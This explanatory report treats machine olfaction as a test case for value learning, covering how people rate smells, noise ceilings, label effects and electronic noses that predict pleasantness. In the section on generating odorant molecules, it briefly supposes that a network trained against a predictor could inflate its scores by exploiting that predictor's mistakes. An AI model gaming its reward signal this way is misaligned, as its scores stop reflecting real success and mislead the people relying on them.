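# Machine Olfaction and Flavor Prediction as a Test of Learning Preferences the Learner Does Not Share

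## The problem: learning a judgment the learner cannot make

Machine olfaction builds sensors and computer models to identify smells or predict how people will respond to them. Flavor prediction applies similar methods to food and drink. In both, a machine that, as far as anyone knows, enjoys nothing has to predict a human judgment, often whether people will find something pleasant.

A neural network can be trained to predict how pleasant people would find the smell of a molecule that exists only as a drawing. The network is a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples, in this case known odorants (molecules that people can smell) and what people reported about them. Given a list of the new molecule's atoms and the bonds between them, it outputs, say, a pleasantness rating from 0 to 100. Nobody has smelled the molecule, so there is no answer to look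 up. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) listed about 500,000 likely odorants whose properties nobody had measured. Most had never existed outside a computer, and the team's trained panel would have needed about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to rate them all. The team's network predicted odor descriptors, such as "garlic" or "floral", rather than liking. Other groups have also predicted pleasantness from structure, as Dikeçligil and Gottfried (2023) recount in *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, a review of human smell.

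Companies already sell such predictions. Osmo, a startup founded by Lee's co-author Alex Wiltschko, helps fragrance brands design new scents, and Wiltschko now claims its model has "human-level olfactory intelligence." Not everyone is convinced the technology can work as promised, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

### From molecule to smell, and from smell to flavor

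Smelling starts when inhaled air carries volatile (easily evaporated) molecules to a patch of nerve cells high in the nasal cavity. Each cell carries one type of receptor, a protein that binds certain molecules. Humans have nearly 900 genes for these receptors, about 400 of which work. Each kind of molecule binds to several types of receptor, and each type binds several kinds of molecule, so the brain receives a pattern of activity across many receptors, which Dikeçligil and Gottfried call a combinatorial code.

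People differ in which smell receptors work, and the difference can affect what they like. Androstenone, a musky steroid, activates a receptor called OR7D4. People whose gene variants impair that receptor are less sensitive to androstenone and find it less unpleasant than other people do. Two people sniffing the same vial may therefore start from different signals, before memory or culture affects their response. Effects this clear are probably the exception, since most everyday smells are mixtures of dozens of molecules and each molecule usually binds more than one receptor. The smell of popcorn involves about 50 volatile compounds, and that of chocolate about 600.

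Smell is harder to predict from physics than color or pitch. Wavelength maps to color, and pitch rises steadily with frequency, but no one has found a comparable number that predicts a molecule's smell. In explaining why odor is harder, *A systematic review of data and models for predicting food flavor* points out that the eye uses three types of cone cell for color and the tongue has receptors for five basic tastes. Similar molecules can smell quite different, and dissimilar ones can smell almost the same. In examples from *Hierarchies of smell*, adding a single methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to an odorant sometimes leaves the smell unchanged and sometimes eliminates it.

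Pleasantness may be the nearest thing to a scale for odor. In one analysis that Dikeçligil and Gottfried review, it accounted for 30% of the variation among people's odor descriptions and correlated with the chemical features on which molecules differ most. This is a reason to think a learner could predict liking from molecular structure. But the reviewers also suggest that, because odorants from similar sources, such as flowers, tend to share chemical features, people may be responding to the flowers rather than the chemistry. If so, a learner could predict liking quite well from chemical features that have little to do with why people like the smell.

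While someone eats, volatile molecules travel from the mouth up the back of the throat to the same receptors used in sniffing. *Flavor science in the context of research on electronic cigarettes* reports that most researchers define flavor as the single perception the brain forms by combining smell, taste and chemesthesis, which is chemical feeling such as the burn of chili or the coolness of menthol. The philosopher Barry Smith uses jellybeans and a nose clip to demonstrate how much smell contributes. Maughan, in *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell*, reports that a yellow jellybean tasted only mildly sugary with the clip on but tasted of pineapple once it was removed. A model that predicted liking for food from the tongue's five tastes alone would miss the pineapple flavor.

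### The learning problem in symbols

Let *x* stand for the stimulus, *i* for the person, *t* for the occasion and *y* for the rating the person reports. A rating *y*(*x*, *i*, *t*) is what one person said about one smell on one occasion. A learner is any machine or model that predicts a human judgment. It receives some description of *x*, and perhaps some facts about *i*, and predicts *y*.

The DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge, a public contest among research teams, is a real example. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* describes its data. In it, 49 untrained people smelled 476 molecules at two concentrations each and rated their pleasantness from 0 ("extremely unpleasant") to 100 ("extremely pleasant"). So *x* is a molecule at a given concentration, and *i* runs from 1 to 49. The volunteers smelled only 20 of the molecules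 a second time, so most of the data has a single *t*.

It helps to split each rating into parts:

*y*(*x*, *i*, *t*) = *m*(*x*) + *p*(*x*, *i*) + *e*(*x*, *i*, *t*)

Here *m* is the panel mean, the average over everyone who rated the sample. Personal taste, *p*, is the stable amount by which one person differs from that average, and *e* is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose a panel gives a smoky odorant a mean of 40, and one member rates it 62 on Monday and 58 on Friday. Her average is 60, so the best estimate of her *p* for this smell is +20, which leaves +2 and −2 as estimates of *e*. This estimate of *p* is rough because it rests on only two ratings. A single rating can't separate *p* from *e* for that smell, and most of the DREAM data are single ratings.

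The split also involves an unstated decision about what to count as error. Dikeçligil and Gottfried note that the aroma of pizza can make a hungry diner salivate and disgust someone recovering from food poisoning. The notation includes that disgust in *e*, along with slips of the hand, although the disgust is not random. A learner that knew the person's state of health could predict some of it.

The contest posed two tasks on these data, according to *DREAMTools*, a description of the scoring software. One was to predict the ratings of each of the 49 people, and the other was to predict the average and spread of the ratings across them. A learner that captures only *m* can predict the averages well without predicting how one person differs from the rest. In both tasks, the organizers scored pleasantness predictions by their correlation with the human ratings over 69 test molecules.

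Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. To calculate it, we take each number's distance from the mean of its own list, multiply the paired distances, and add up the products. We then divide that sum by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squared distances. The result, *r*, lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Here is an invented example with four odorants.

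| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| Learner 1 | 45 | 35 | 55 | 65 | 0.8 |
| Learner 2 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 1.0 |

The human ratings differ from their mean by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and Learner 1's predictions differ from theirs by −5, −15, 5 and 15. The products of these paired differences add up to 800, and their squares add up to 2,000 and 500. Dividing 800 by the square root of 2,000 × 500 gives a correlation of 0.8. Learner 1 scores below 1 because it puts A above B. Learner 2 gets a perfect score while predicting that people will be neutral about everything, including a smell they rate at 20. Correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the predictions, but not on their level. That is enough to pick the best of four candidate perfumes, but not to tell whether anyone would want to wear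 it.

### Four things a learner may lack

Someone with a healthy nose who sniffs a rose has a sensor that responds to it, a felt experience of its smell, a liking for that smell, and usually some preference about the world, such as wanting roses in the house. These normally occur together, but they can occur separately. A person who has lost the sense of smell has neither the working sensor nor the experience, but may still care a lot about not serving rancid milk. A perfumer can smell a customer's favorite musk and dislike it. People also experience some smells without liking or disliking them.

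In this report, a system has a preference of its own if it is disposed to favor one outcome over another on its own account, whether or not it will ever sense the result. Under this definition, the three main kinds of learner compare as follows.

| Learner | Sensor for the stimulus | Felt experience | Liking or disliking | Preference of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic nose | Present, but unlike human receptors | No sign of any | Absent | Absent |
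| Molecular model | Absent; the input is a chemical structure | No sign of any | Absent | Absent |
| Language model | Absent; the input is text | Disputed in general; no smelling to have it of | None that could come from smelling | Disputed |

An electronic nose uses the combined response of an array of chemical sensors to identify or rate odors. Maughan mentions metal oxides and quartz crystals among the sensor materials. The device responds to the air in front of it but detects far fewer smells than an animal's nose.

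A molecular model predicts smell from a chemical's structure and has no contact with the air. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the panel described one purchased chemical as buttery, sweet and dairy-like, but chemical analysis traced the smell to a contaminant, diacetyl, a well-known buttery odorant. The network had based its prediction on the structure named on the label, so a mismatch with the panel's description would count against it even if its prediction for the pure substance were right.

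A language model, a network trained to continue text, is even further removed from smell. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) includes 175 questions in which the model receives two molecules, as names or as character strings that encode their structure, and must pick the one people would find more pleasant. The model can rely only on what it learned from text, some of it written by people who had smelled the things they described.

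Philosophers have focused most on the missing experience, and whether a predictor needs it is still debated. The diacetyl case suggests that the missing sensor may sometimes matter more for prediction. The missing preference, by contrast, removes one source of error. A human taster asked to predict what other people will like can slip into reporting what she likes. A molecular model can't make that mistake because it has no preferences, although its training data can bias it toward the tastes of the people who supplied the ratings.

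### Value learning, and why compare it with odor prediction

Value learning means inferring what people value from their reports, choices or behavior, so that an AI system can act on it. It is used because designers cannot write out in advance everything people want from such a system. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces the approach to research on learning objectives from human feedback "rather than hand-coding them". Some methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, estimate which goals would explain an agent's observed actions. Others rely on people saying which of two results they prefer.

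A reward model learns from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs, and developers use those scores to train the system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers proposed reward models in their modern form as a tool for studying value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people value. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which developers collect comparisons between pairs of outputs, fit the reward model to them, train the system to earn high scores, and repeat the process with its new outputs. If *R*(*a*) is the score of output *a*, the standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* as exp(*R*(*a*)) / (exp(*R*(*a*)) + exp(*R*(*b*))). Under this formula, people choose an output scored 2 over one scored 1 about 73% of the time. Fitting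 the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reward modeling remains a core part of training language models from human feedback, according to *DynaCF* (2026).

Odor prediction also has a subjective target. Lee and colleagues state that no reliable instrument exists for measuring odor perception, so they needed a panel. Both fields rely on people's reports and usually pool them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers. A panel mean has the same weakness. Cilantro smells herbal and floral to some people and soapy to others, which *Smell Is Emotion* ties to differences in their receptor genes. If half a panel rates it 90 and half rates it 10, the mean is 50, and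 a learner that correctly predicts the mean is off by 40 points for every panelist.

Smell is an attractive test case because predictions about it can be checked quickly with new people. In *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues (2010) tuned their device to one group's ratings, then tested its predictions for new odorants with people outside that group. There is no comparably quick way to check whether someone will be glad, ten years later, that they followed a chatbot's advice.

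Odor chemistry has a version of the training loop. Zhang and Guan (2026), in *De Novo Generation of Odorant Molecules with Targeted Olfactory Receptor Activation Patterns*, used a trained predictor as the reward for a second network that generates molecules. Their predictor estimates which of 20 receptors a molecule will bind, not how people judge it, so it is not a reward model in the sense above. Nobody has yet tested the generated molecules in the laboratory, so their high scores are only the predictor's estimates, which the second network could have raised by exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

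The comparison with value learning is an interpretation of research done for other purposes. Lee's team wanted a map of odors for chemists and neuroscientists. Kowalewski, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Based Modelling of Human and Insect Olfaction*, screened more than 10 million compounds for insect repellents with a pleasant smell. *Sniff AI* (2024) does connect smell with AI alignment, but its experiment tests whether a language model can guess a scent from a person's description, which involves perception rather than liking. Applying these results to values requires assuming that finding a smell pleasant is enough like valuing something, which none of these researchers needed to assume. That assumption seems fair for choosing a shampoo, but much weaker for a former smoker who still loves the smell of tobacco and wants none of it in the house.

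## How people report smells, and how far the reports can be trusted

Every human rating that a learner trains on is someone's answer to a question about a smell, and the form of the question limits the answer. The most open form is free description, in which people write whatever comes to mind. *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors* (Bierling, Croy and colleagues, 2025) contains descriptions and ratings from 1,227 people in Germany, most of whom smelled ten odorants each. The team made the descriptions comparable by cutting each one down to its key terms, so an entry about something lemony, a little fruity and like a cleaning agent became "lemon", "fruity" and "cleaning agent". Free description can capture a smell that no researcher thought to ask about, but this editing removes qualifiers such as "a little", and many terms appear too rarely for a learner to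 learn much from them. The 100 top-ranked descriptions covered about 70% of the 37,041 collected.

People also differ in how much they write. *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules* (Keller and Vosshall, 2016) is the source of the ratings used in the DREAM contest. Its 55 participants were given 1,000 samples and could add their own words. One participant described only two samples, as "burnt" and "paint", while another described 803 and used "pencil" and "eraser" more than 130 times each. Both had an above-average sense of smell, so the researchers attributed the difference to behavior rather than perception.

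Having people choose words from a fixed list solves part of this problem. Their answers are easy to compare, but they can't properly describe a smell the list doesn't cover. The rules for choosing can also limit what people report. In *Olfactory Perception in Relation to the Physicochemical Odor Space*, each participant had to pick the two best-fitting words out of twelve, so someone who found an odor both pungent and irritating could not also call it flowery. Rate-all-that-apply avoids that by letting people score the strength of every listed word that fits. Keller and Vosshall used this format with 20 words, and their volunteers disagreed widely about when a word fits. One person applied 508 words in total and another 9,678. Three people never used "fish", while one used it for more than half of the samples.

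A rating on a pleasantness scale records how much someone likes a smell but not why. People also use rating scales differently. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* shows that when three DREAM volunteers rated intensity from 0 to 100, one spread the ratings evenly, one favored 100 and one stayed near 50. Ranking each person's ratings removes these differences. In *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, Keller, Hempstead and colleagues (2012) had 391 New Yorkers rate 66 odors on seven-point scales, then converted each person's ratings to ranks before comparing men with women or young with old. But a ranking, like a correlation, doesn't show whether the person likes any of the smells.

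People can judge how similar two smells are without using odor words, and researchers can use these judgments to draw a map that places similar odorants close together. The map doesn't show which smells people enjoy. Making it also takes a lot of sniffing, since the 74 odorants in the German study would form 2,701 pairs, and noses adapt quickly.

### What language and training do to the words

*Odors are expressible in language* (Majid and Burenhult, 2014) reports that English speakers correctly name only about half of familiar smells such as coffee and peanut butter. When an earlier researcher gave people a lemon odor, their answers included air freshener, magic marker and "some kind of fruit". Most English descriptions of smells name a source ("like a banana") or evaluate the smell ("stinky"). Few name a quality that many sources share, the way "red" names a color that many objects share.

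To find out whether this is true of people in general or only of English speakers, Majid and Burenhult studied speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of the Malay Peninsula. Jahai has more than a dozen verbs for kinds of smell, including one that covers petrol, smoke and bat droppings. Ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age named 12 scratch-and-sniff odors and 80 color chips in their own languages. The researchers measured agreement as the chance that two answers picked at random would match. If six of ten people say "lemon" and four say "cleaner", the score is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47.

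The Jahai agreed with one another about as well on odors as on colors, while the Americans agreed far less on odors than on colors. The Americans' odor descriptions averaged about 66 letters, against fewer than five for the Jahai. The samples were small, with ten men per group. The Jahai agreed less than the Americans about colors, which made it easier for their odor score to match their color score. But they agreed more than the Americans about odors, even though the test odors were familiar to the Americans and not to them. The British Psychological Society describes similar findings for the Maniq, whose language also has an elaborate smell vocabulary.

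A learner trained on English odor descriptors partly learns what molecules remind English speakers of. Even a good odor vocabulary isn't enough to establish what people like. The Jahai, for example, use one word for the musty smell of mushrooms, deadwood and stale food. They don't necessarily find the smell unpleasant, but they would not eat cooked food that smelled of it.

Panel training, which Lee and colleagues used for their odor map, teaches a shared vocabulary. Panelists typically practice on reference samples until they apply the same word to the same smell. Bierling and colleagues credit expert databases with high reliability, but warn that ready-made labels prime what people perceive and that a few experts may not represent the public. Some of the agreement gained through training is only about words. Two panelists who have both learned to call a reference sample "musky" will agree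 on the word even if the sample smells different to each of them. Even a perfectly shared vocabulary would not make them like the same smells.

### Splitting a rating into three parts

Pleasantness ratings are numbers, so we can ask how much of their variation is worth predicting. A rating is the sum of *m*, the panel mean; *p*, one person's stable taste; and *e*, whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Here *m* is the true mean, the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. *M*, *P* and *E* are the variances of the three parts across odorants, and we assume the parts are unrelated.

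If one person rates the same odorants twice, the two sets of ratings share *m* and *p* but not *e*, so they should correlate at (*M* + *P*) / (*M* + *P* + *E*), which is that person's test-retest reliability. Ratings from two different people share only *m*, so they should correlate at *M* / (*M* + *P* + *E*).

Suppose researchers collect each rating once and find that pairs of people correlate at 0.2. Then the shared component *m* accounts for 20% of the variance, and the other 80% could be personal taste, inconsistency or any mixture of the two. Researchers can separate these by collecting a second round of ratings from the same people. If each person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.7, personal taste accounts for 50% of the variance and inconsistency for 30%. If they correlate at only 0.2, there is no stable personal taste to learn.

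The clearest demonstration comes from a study of pictures, *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), in which 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rated them again a week later. Among the women told to follow their own taste, shared judgments explained 16% of the variance in the art ratings, personal taste 47% and leftover error 23%. For faces, the shared part was 45% and personal taste 26%. Most of what remained was some women's tendency to rate everything higher than others did. The ratings can't show whether these women liked the pictures more or just used the scale more generously, and the same doubt applies to anyone who gives every perfume an 80.

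Keller and colleagues report that the same person's ratings of a smell's intensity on two visits correlated at 0.66, and different people's at 0.36. They averaged each person's two visits before comparing people, which halves the variance due to inconsistency. After correcting for that, the formulas above imply that about 30% of the variance in a single rating comes from *m*, 36% from stable personal differences and 34% from inconsistency. These figures are rough because the study used rank correlations and reported medians.

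People agreed much more about pleasantness, with a median correlation of 0.68 between them. That figure depends heavily on the choice of odors, which ran from vanilla to sweaty socks. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* used seven odors, including strawberry and feces, and found an average correlation of 0.83 between raters. A perfume company choosing among 50 florals should expect much less agreement. Floral odors also divided Keller's New Yorkers more than any others.

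The inconsistency seems to arise from one sniff to the next. Keller and colleagues had 56 people rate 15 samples eight times, and the ratings differed as much after half an hour as after an average of 519 days. Personal taste apparently lasts more than a year, which should help anyone trying to learn it. The result also suggests that repeating a sample within one session can average out much of the error.

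Some of the error may come from the sample rather than the person. Keller and Vosshall presented 20 odorants twice and could not explain why the intensity ratings and descriptors for three of them at high concentration changed substantially.

### The noise ceiling

Inconsistent ratings limit the score of even a perfect learner. Call the true score *T* and its variance *V*. For one person, *T* is *m* + *p*. The recorded ratings are *y* = *T* + *e*, and *e* has variance *E*. As before, two rounds of ratings correlate at

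*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*).

Now let a learner output *T* exactly. Its covariance with the ratings (the average product of their distances from their means) is *V*, because *e* is unrelated to *T*. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, √*V* for the learner and √(*V* + *E*) for the ratings, gives their correlation:

*V* / (√*V* × √(*V* + *E*)) = √(*V* / (*V* + *E*)) = √*r*.

This limit, the noise ceiling, is higher than *r* because a retest compares two noisy lists, while a perfect learner's list has no noise. In the German study, 60 people rated six odors twice, about a week apart, and their pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.81. A perfect learner's predictions could correlate at √0.81, or 0.9, with one round of those ratings. It would predict people's ratings better than their own earlier ratings do, without cheating. The researchers chose four of the six odors for their extreme ratings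 on scales such as pleasantness and disgust, so reliability and the ceiling would probably be lower for ordinary odors.

If the predictor is noisy too, the ceiling falls further. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, a brain-imaging study, derives the general ceiling as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A typical molecular model always gives the same output for the same structure, so its reliability is 1. An electronic nose's readings vary even for the same sample. If they had a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.81, even an ideal formula for predicting the ratings from the readings could reach only √(0.9 × 0.81), about 0.85.

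Averaging over people raises the ceiling. Suppose *k* people each rate every odorant once, and any two of them correlate at *a*. If we set the total variance of one person's ratings to 1, the shared part is *a* and everything else, personal taste included, is 1 − *a*. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the rest by *k*, provided that people's deviations are independent. The reliability of the panel mean is therefore

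*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) / *k*) = *ka* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *a* = 0.2 and 15 raters, it gives 3 / 3.8, or about 0.79. A learner that predicted the true mean exactly would correlate with the panel mean at √0.79, about 0.89. A single rater's answers would correlate with the true mean at √0.2, about 0.45.

In Leder's data, any two women agreed about the artworks at only about 0.2. With about 47 women in each instruction group, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.92 for each group's average, and the researchers found the same figure using Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate. The averages were reliable because each group had enough women for their differences to average out. A high reliability for a panel mean is therefore no evidence that its members like the same things.

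Researchers without a second round of ratings can still estimate how reliable an average rating is. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes a method used in a hearing experiment. The researchers randomly split the participants in half, correlated the two halves' results, corrected for the smaller groups with the Spearman-Brown formula, and repeated this 1,000 times. This method can't measure how consistent any one person is.

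The table gives two upper limits on how well a learner can predict one person's ratings in a single round. One applies if the learner knows only the true mean, and the other applies if it also knows that person's taste.

| Ratings | Correlation between two people | Same person, two occasions | Ceiling knowing only the true mean | Ceiling knowing personal taste too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art, Leder and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
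| Faces, Leder and colleagues | about 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Odor intensity, Keller and colleagues, corrected for averaging | about 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Whether a score is good therefore depends on whose ratings the learner is predicting. A correlation of 0.6 with the 15-person panel mean in the example leaves plenty of room for improvement. But when different people's ratings correlate at only 0.2, a learner that reaches 0.6 with one person's ratings has done better than it could by knowing the true mean, so it must have picked up something about that person.

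### When a label changes the liking

The noise ceiling accounts only for errors that differ between occasions or between people. If something pushes everyone's ratings the same way every time, as the name on the vial can, it becomes part of *T*, and the ratings look reliable.

The psychologists Herz and von Clef showed in 2001 that people's liking for an odor depends on what the experimenter calls it. According to the textbook *Sensation & Perception* (Oxford University Press), volunteers evaluated the same odorants at two sessions a week apart, with a positive label at one and a negative label at the other. A mixture of isovaleric and butyric acids was labeled "Parmesan cheese" at one session and "vomit" at the other, and people's evaluations differed greatly.

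The order of the labels mattered as well. Stevenson's review *Olfactory illusions* (2011) reports that people who first smelled a pine odor labeled "toilet cleaner" liked it only a little more when it was later labeled "Christmas tree". Liking changed more when the labels came in the opposite order. Stevenson takes this as a sign that people were not just giving the answer the label suggested, since the second label should then have had as much effect as the first. But people may remember roughly what they said a week earlier and try to be consistent, which would produce the same pattern without any change in how the pine smelled to them.

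In *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing*, De Araujo, Rolls and colleagues (2005) looked for the effect in the brain. According to Scientific American's *Ooh, That Smell*, they scanned 12 people while delivering isovaleric acid with a cheddar flavor and showing the words "cheddar cheese" or "body odor" on a screen. Isovaleric acid occurs in both cheese and sweat, so either label was plausible. People rated the odor as significantly more unpleasant when it was labeled "body odor". *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion*, a later account that describes the experiment as its author's own work, adds that the pleasantness ratings correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, toward the front of the brain.

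This makes it less likely that people felt the same thing both times and only reported it differently. But the researchers also delivered clean air with the same labels, and HealthDay's *Science Sniffs Out the Secrets of Scent* reports that the label "cheddar cheese" activated the same area even without an odor. The researchers could not say whether people imagined cheese on top of an unchanged smell or the word altered how the brain processed the smell. Either would change what people experience, but only the second would change their response to the odor itself.

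Researchers can avoid relying on people's reports by measuring their behavior. Stevenson describes a 2007 experiment in which his team gave people a weak sugar solution with the odor of durian, a fruit that smells fruity, cheesy and a little like vomit. People who had just smelled unpleasant odors rated the drink as more pleasant than people who had just smelled nice ones, and they drank more of it. They also drank more when nobody had to rate anything first, so they can't have been trying to match their own ratings. Pleasant and unpleasant pictures had no such effect. This is better evidence of a changed experience than the brain scans are, although the experiment tested the effect of other odors rather than of words.

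The words people use for a smell can probably change without much change in the smell they perceive. *The color of odors* reports that 54 tasters described a white wine as they would a red one after the experimenters had colored it with an odorless red dye. The researchers concluded that the illusion arises when tasters put the odor into words. How people describe a smell therefore seems open to influence at the last step, while how much they like it seems open to influence earlier.

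The name given to a smell can bias the ratings a learner is trained on. If every panelist smells isovaleric acid under the name "cheddar", the ratings will be high and repeatable, and a learner that predicts them up to the noise ceiling will still overestimate how much people like the same smell in a locker room. Experimenters can address this by hiding the names, as Keller and colleagues did by putting only barcodes on the vials, or by recording the name as part of the stimulus.

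### Hunger, exposure and time

Hunger changes liking in a more predictable way. The smell of a dish usually becomes less pleasant to someone who has just eaten their fill of it, while the smells of other foods change less. Hunger's effect on the three-part split depends on when people are tested. If they are tested at random times of day, hunger adds to *e*. If everyone is tested just before lunch, it raises *m* for food odors, and if one volunteer always skips breakfast, it looks like part of her personal taste. Bierling's team told people doing the test at home not to eat, smoke or drink coffee for 30 minutes beforehand. That limits lingering tastes, but someone who ate a large lunch half an hour earlier is still full.

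A change in a person's physical state can also make her seem inconsistent when she isn't. *MHC-correlated odour preferences in humans and the use of oral contraceptives* compared women's ratings of body odors across two sessions. In the control group, pleasantness ratings correlated between sessions. Among women who had started taking the pill by the second session, pleasantness ratings correlated no better than chance, although intensity ratings still correlated. A researcher who didn't know these women had started the pill would have concluded that they had no stable preferences, when their preferences may have changed.

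People's ratings of an odor can also change as they smell it repeatedly. In *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing*, 26 people smelled anise and chocolate over 20 trials. Both odors had an average rating of 40.5 out of 100, but individual ratings of anise ranged from 1 to 100. Pleasantness ratings fell significantly among people who liked an odor at first and rose, but not significantly, among those who disliked it. Some of this convergence is probably a statistical effect, because the researchers grouped people by their first rating, and anyone whose first rating was unusually high by chance will tend to give a lower one next time. This effect can't explain a decline that continues over many trials. Intensity ratings also fell in the group that liked the odor, so those people may have found it less pleasant because it smelled weaker to them.

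Repeating samples within a session averages out sniff-to-sniff error, but after enough repeats people are rating a smell they have grown tired of.

Over months and years, exposure is harder to separate from preference. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, familiarity explained 13.5% of the variance in pleasantness ratings, but people also seek out smells they like. Keller and colleagues found that people who regularly wore perfume gave higher ratings to several perfume ingredients, including two that are key to Chanel No. 5, but they could not tell whether wearing perfume caused the liking or resulted from it.

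Even group preferences may not last. A study from 1924 found that women liked menthol and citronella more than men did, and that men preferred cedarwood oil. Keller's team found none of these differences in New Yorkers tested in 2005 and 2006, but found seven others, including that men liked the smell of wood smoke more than women did. Keller's team suggests that the associations men and women have with these smells have changed since the 1920s. Some of the older differences may instead have been flukes, and the people tested in 1924 can't be retested.

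## Electronic noses: sensors trained on human ratings

Measuring the air is the most direct way to give a learner information about a smell. In *Analysis of discrimination mechanisms in the mammalian olfactory system*, Persaud and Dodd (1982) built an electronic nose to test their proposal that mammals don't need a specialized receptor for every smell. They suggested that the nervous system can combine signals from receptors that each respond to many odorants. Their device used semiconductor gas sensors that were just as unselective, and it reliably told a wide variety of odors apart. This showed that unselective receptors could be enough, but it didn't show that mammals rely on them.

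Two poor sensors can distinguish vapors that one can't. Suppose banana vapor gives a reading of 6 on the first sensor and 2 on the second, while garlic vapor gives 3 and 6. A reading of 6 on the first sensor alone could mean banana or a double dose of garlic, but the second sensor would read 2 for the banana and 12 for the garlic. If the readings rise in proportion to the vapor's strength, the ratio between them doesn't depend on the dose, so it identifies the substance.

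### From air to a prediction

An electronic nose takes a baseline reading before it samples an object. *New York Smells* (Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a handheld device with 32 sensors, carried around the city. The device draws in the surrounding air through a side inlet for ten seconds, then air from the object through its snout for another ten. Each sensor produces a curve of its response over time. Software usually reduces the curves to features, such as the height of the peak and the time taken to reach it, though some neural networks take the raw curves.

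The last step is to fit a learner that maps the features to labels supplied by people. A classifier outputs a category, such as "walnut", and a regression outputs a number, such as a pleasantness rating. Both can use the same sensors and features.

Metal oxide sensors are the most widely used type because they are cheap, sensitive and easy to make small, according to *Miniaturized Electronic Noses for Food Quality and Safety*. *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer* puts their detection limit at about one part per million, compared with about 0.1 parts per million for polymer sensors. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) says that sensors that weigh the odorant are highly precise but need carefully controlled surroundings. Carbon nanotubes are a newer option. Manke, writing for the University of California, describes a 16-sensor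 chip that Carla Bassil and colleagues at Berkeley built from nanotubes in 2026.

| Sensor type | What the odorant changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal oxide | Electrical resistance of a heated film | Cheap and sensitive to many gases | Drift; humidity and temperature alter readings |
| Polymer | Resistance, for example as the polymer absorbs molecules and swells | Lower detection limit | Humidity and aging alter readings |
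| Quartz microbalance, surface acoustic wave | Vibration of a coated crystal, as molecules add mass | Precise | Needs stable temperature and complex signal processing |
| Carbon nanotube | Resistance of a film a few nanometers thick | Works at room temperature, so heat-sensitive coatings are possible | Less testing outside the laboratory |

### Predicting the pleasantness of new odors

Haddad and colleagues wanted to know whether an electronic nose could predict how much people would like odors it had never measured. Theirs had eight metal oxide sensors and eight quartz microbalances. They measured 76 odorants about six times each, warming one milliliter of the pure liquid to 50°C and injecting the vapor for 30 seconds. They took four features from each sensor's response curve, including the peak, and added the ratio between every pair of sensors of the same type (28 for each type), for 120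 features in all.

Between 14 and 20 Israeli volunteers rated each odorant twice, marking a line from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant". The researchers scored the marks from 0 to 30 and took the median as the correct answer. They had diluted the samples to seem equally strong, so that people wouldn't simply dislike the strongest ones. The people and the device therefore sampled different concentrations.

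The team then trained a small neural network, with five units in its middle layer, to predict the median rating from the features. When they held back 25 of the 76 odorants from training, the network's predictions for those 25 correlated with the human medians at 0.46. They then ran the finished system on new samples.

| New samples | Raters | Device and human median | One person and human median |
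|---|---|---|---|
| 22 essential oils | 14 Israelis | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 21 single odorants | 18 new Israelis | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The same 22 oils | Ethiopian immigrants | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline figure, "above 80% similarity" to human ratings, comes from dividing the third column by the last. For the oils, 0.64 is about 89% of 0.72. The device therefore predicted the group's taste nearly as well as one person's ratings did, which is impressive for 16 unselective sensors. But one person is a weak standard, because her ratings include her personal taste and her inconsistency. Across all the odors, any two raters correlated at 0.45. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 14 people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.92, so a perfect learner's predictions could correlate with that average at about 0.96. If the median is treated like an average, the device's correlation was about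 two-thirds of that maximum for the oils and, by the same method, about half for the single odorants.

The researchers also report that the device separated pleasant from unpleasant oils with 99% accuracy, and single odorants with 89%. These figures exclude odors that people had rated between 10 and 20 on the 30-point scale, leaving only smells that almost everyone likes or almost everyone hates. Telling those apart is of little use to a perfume company.

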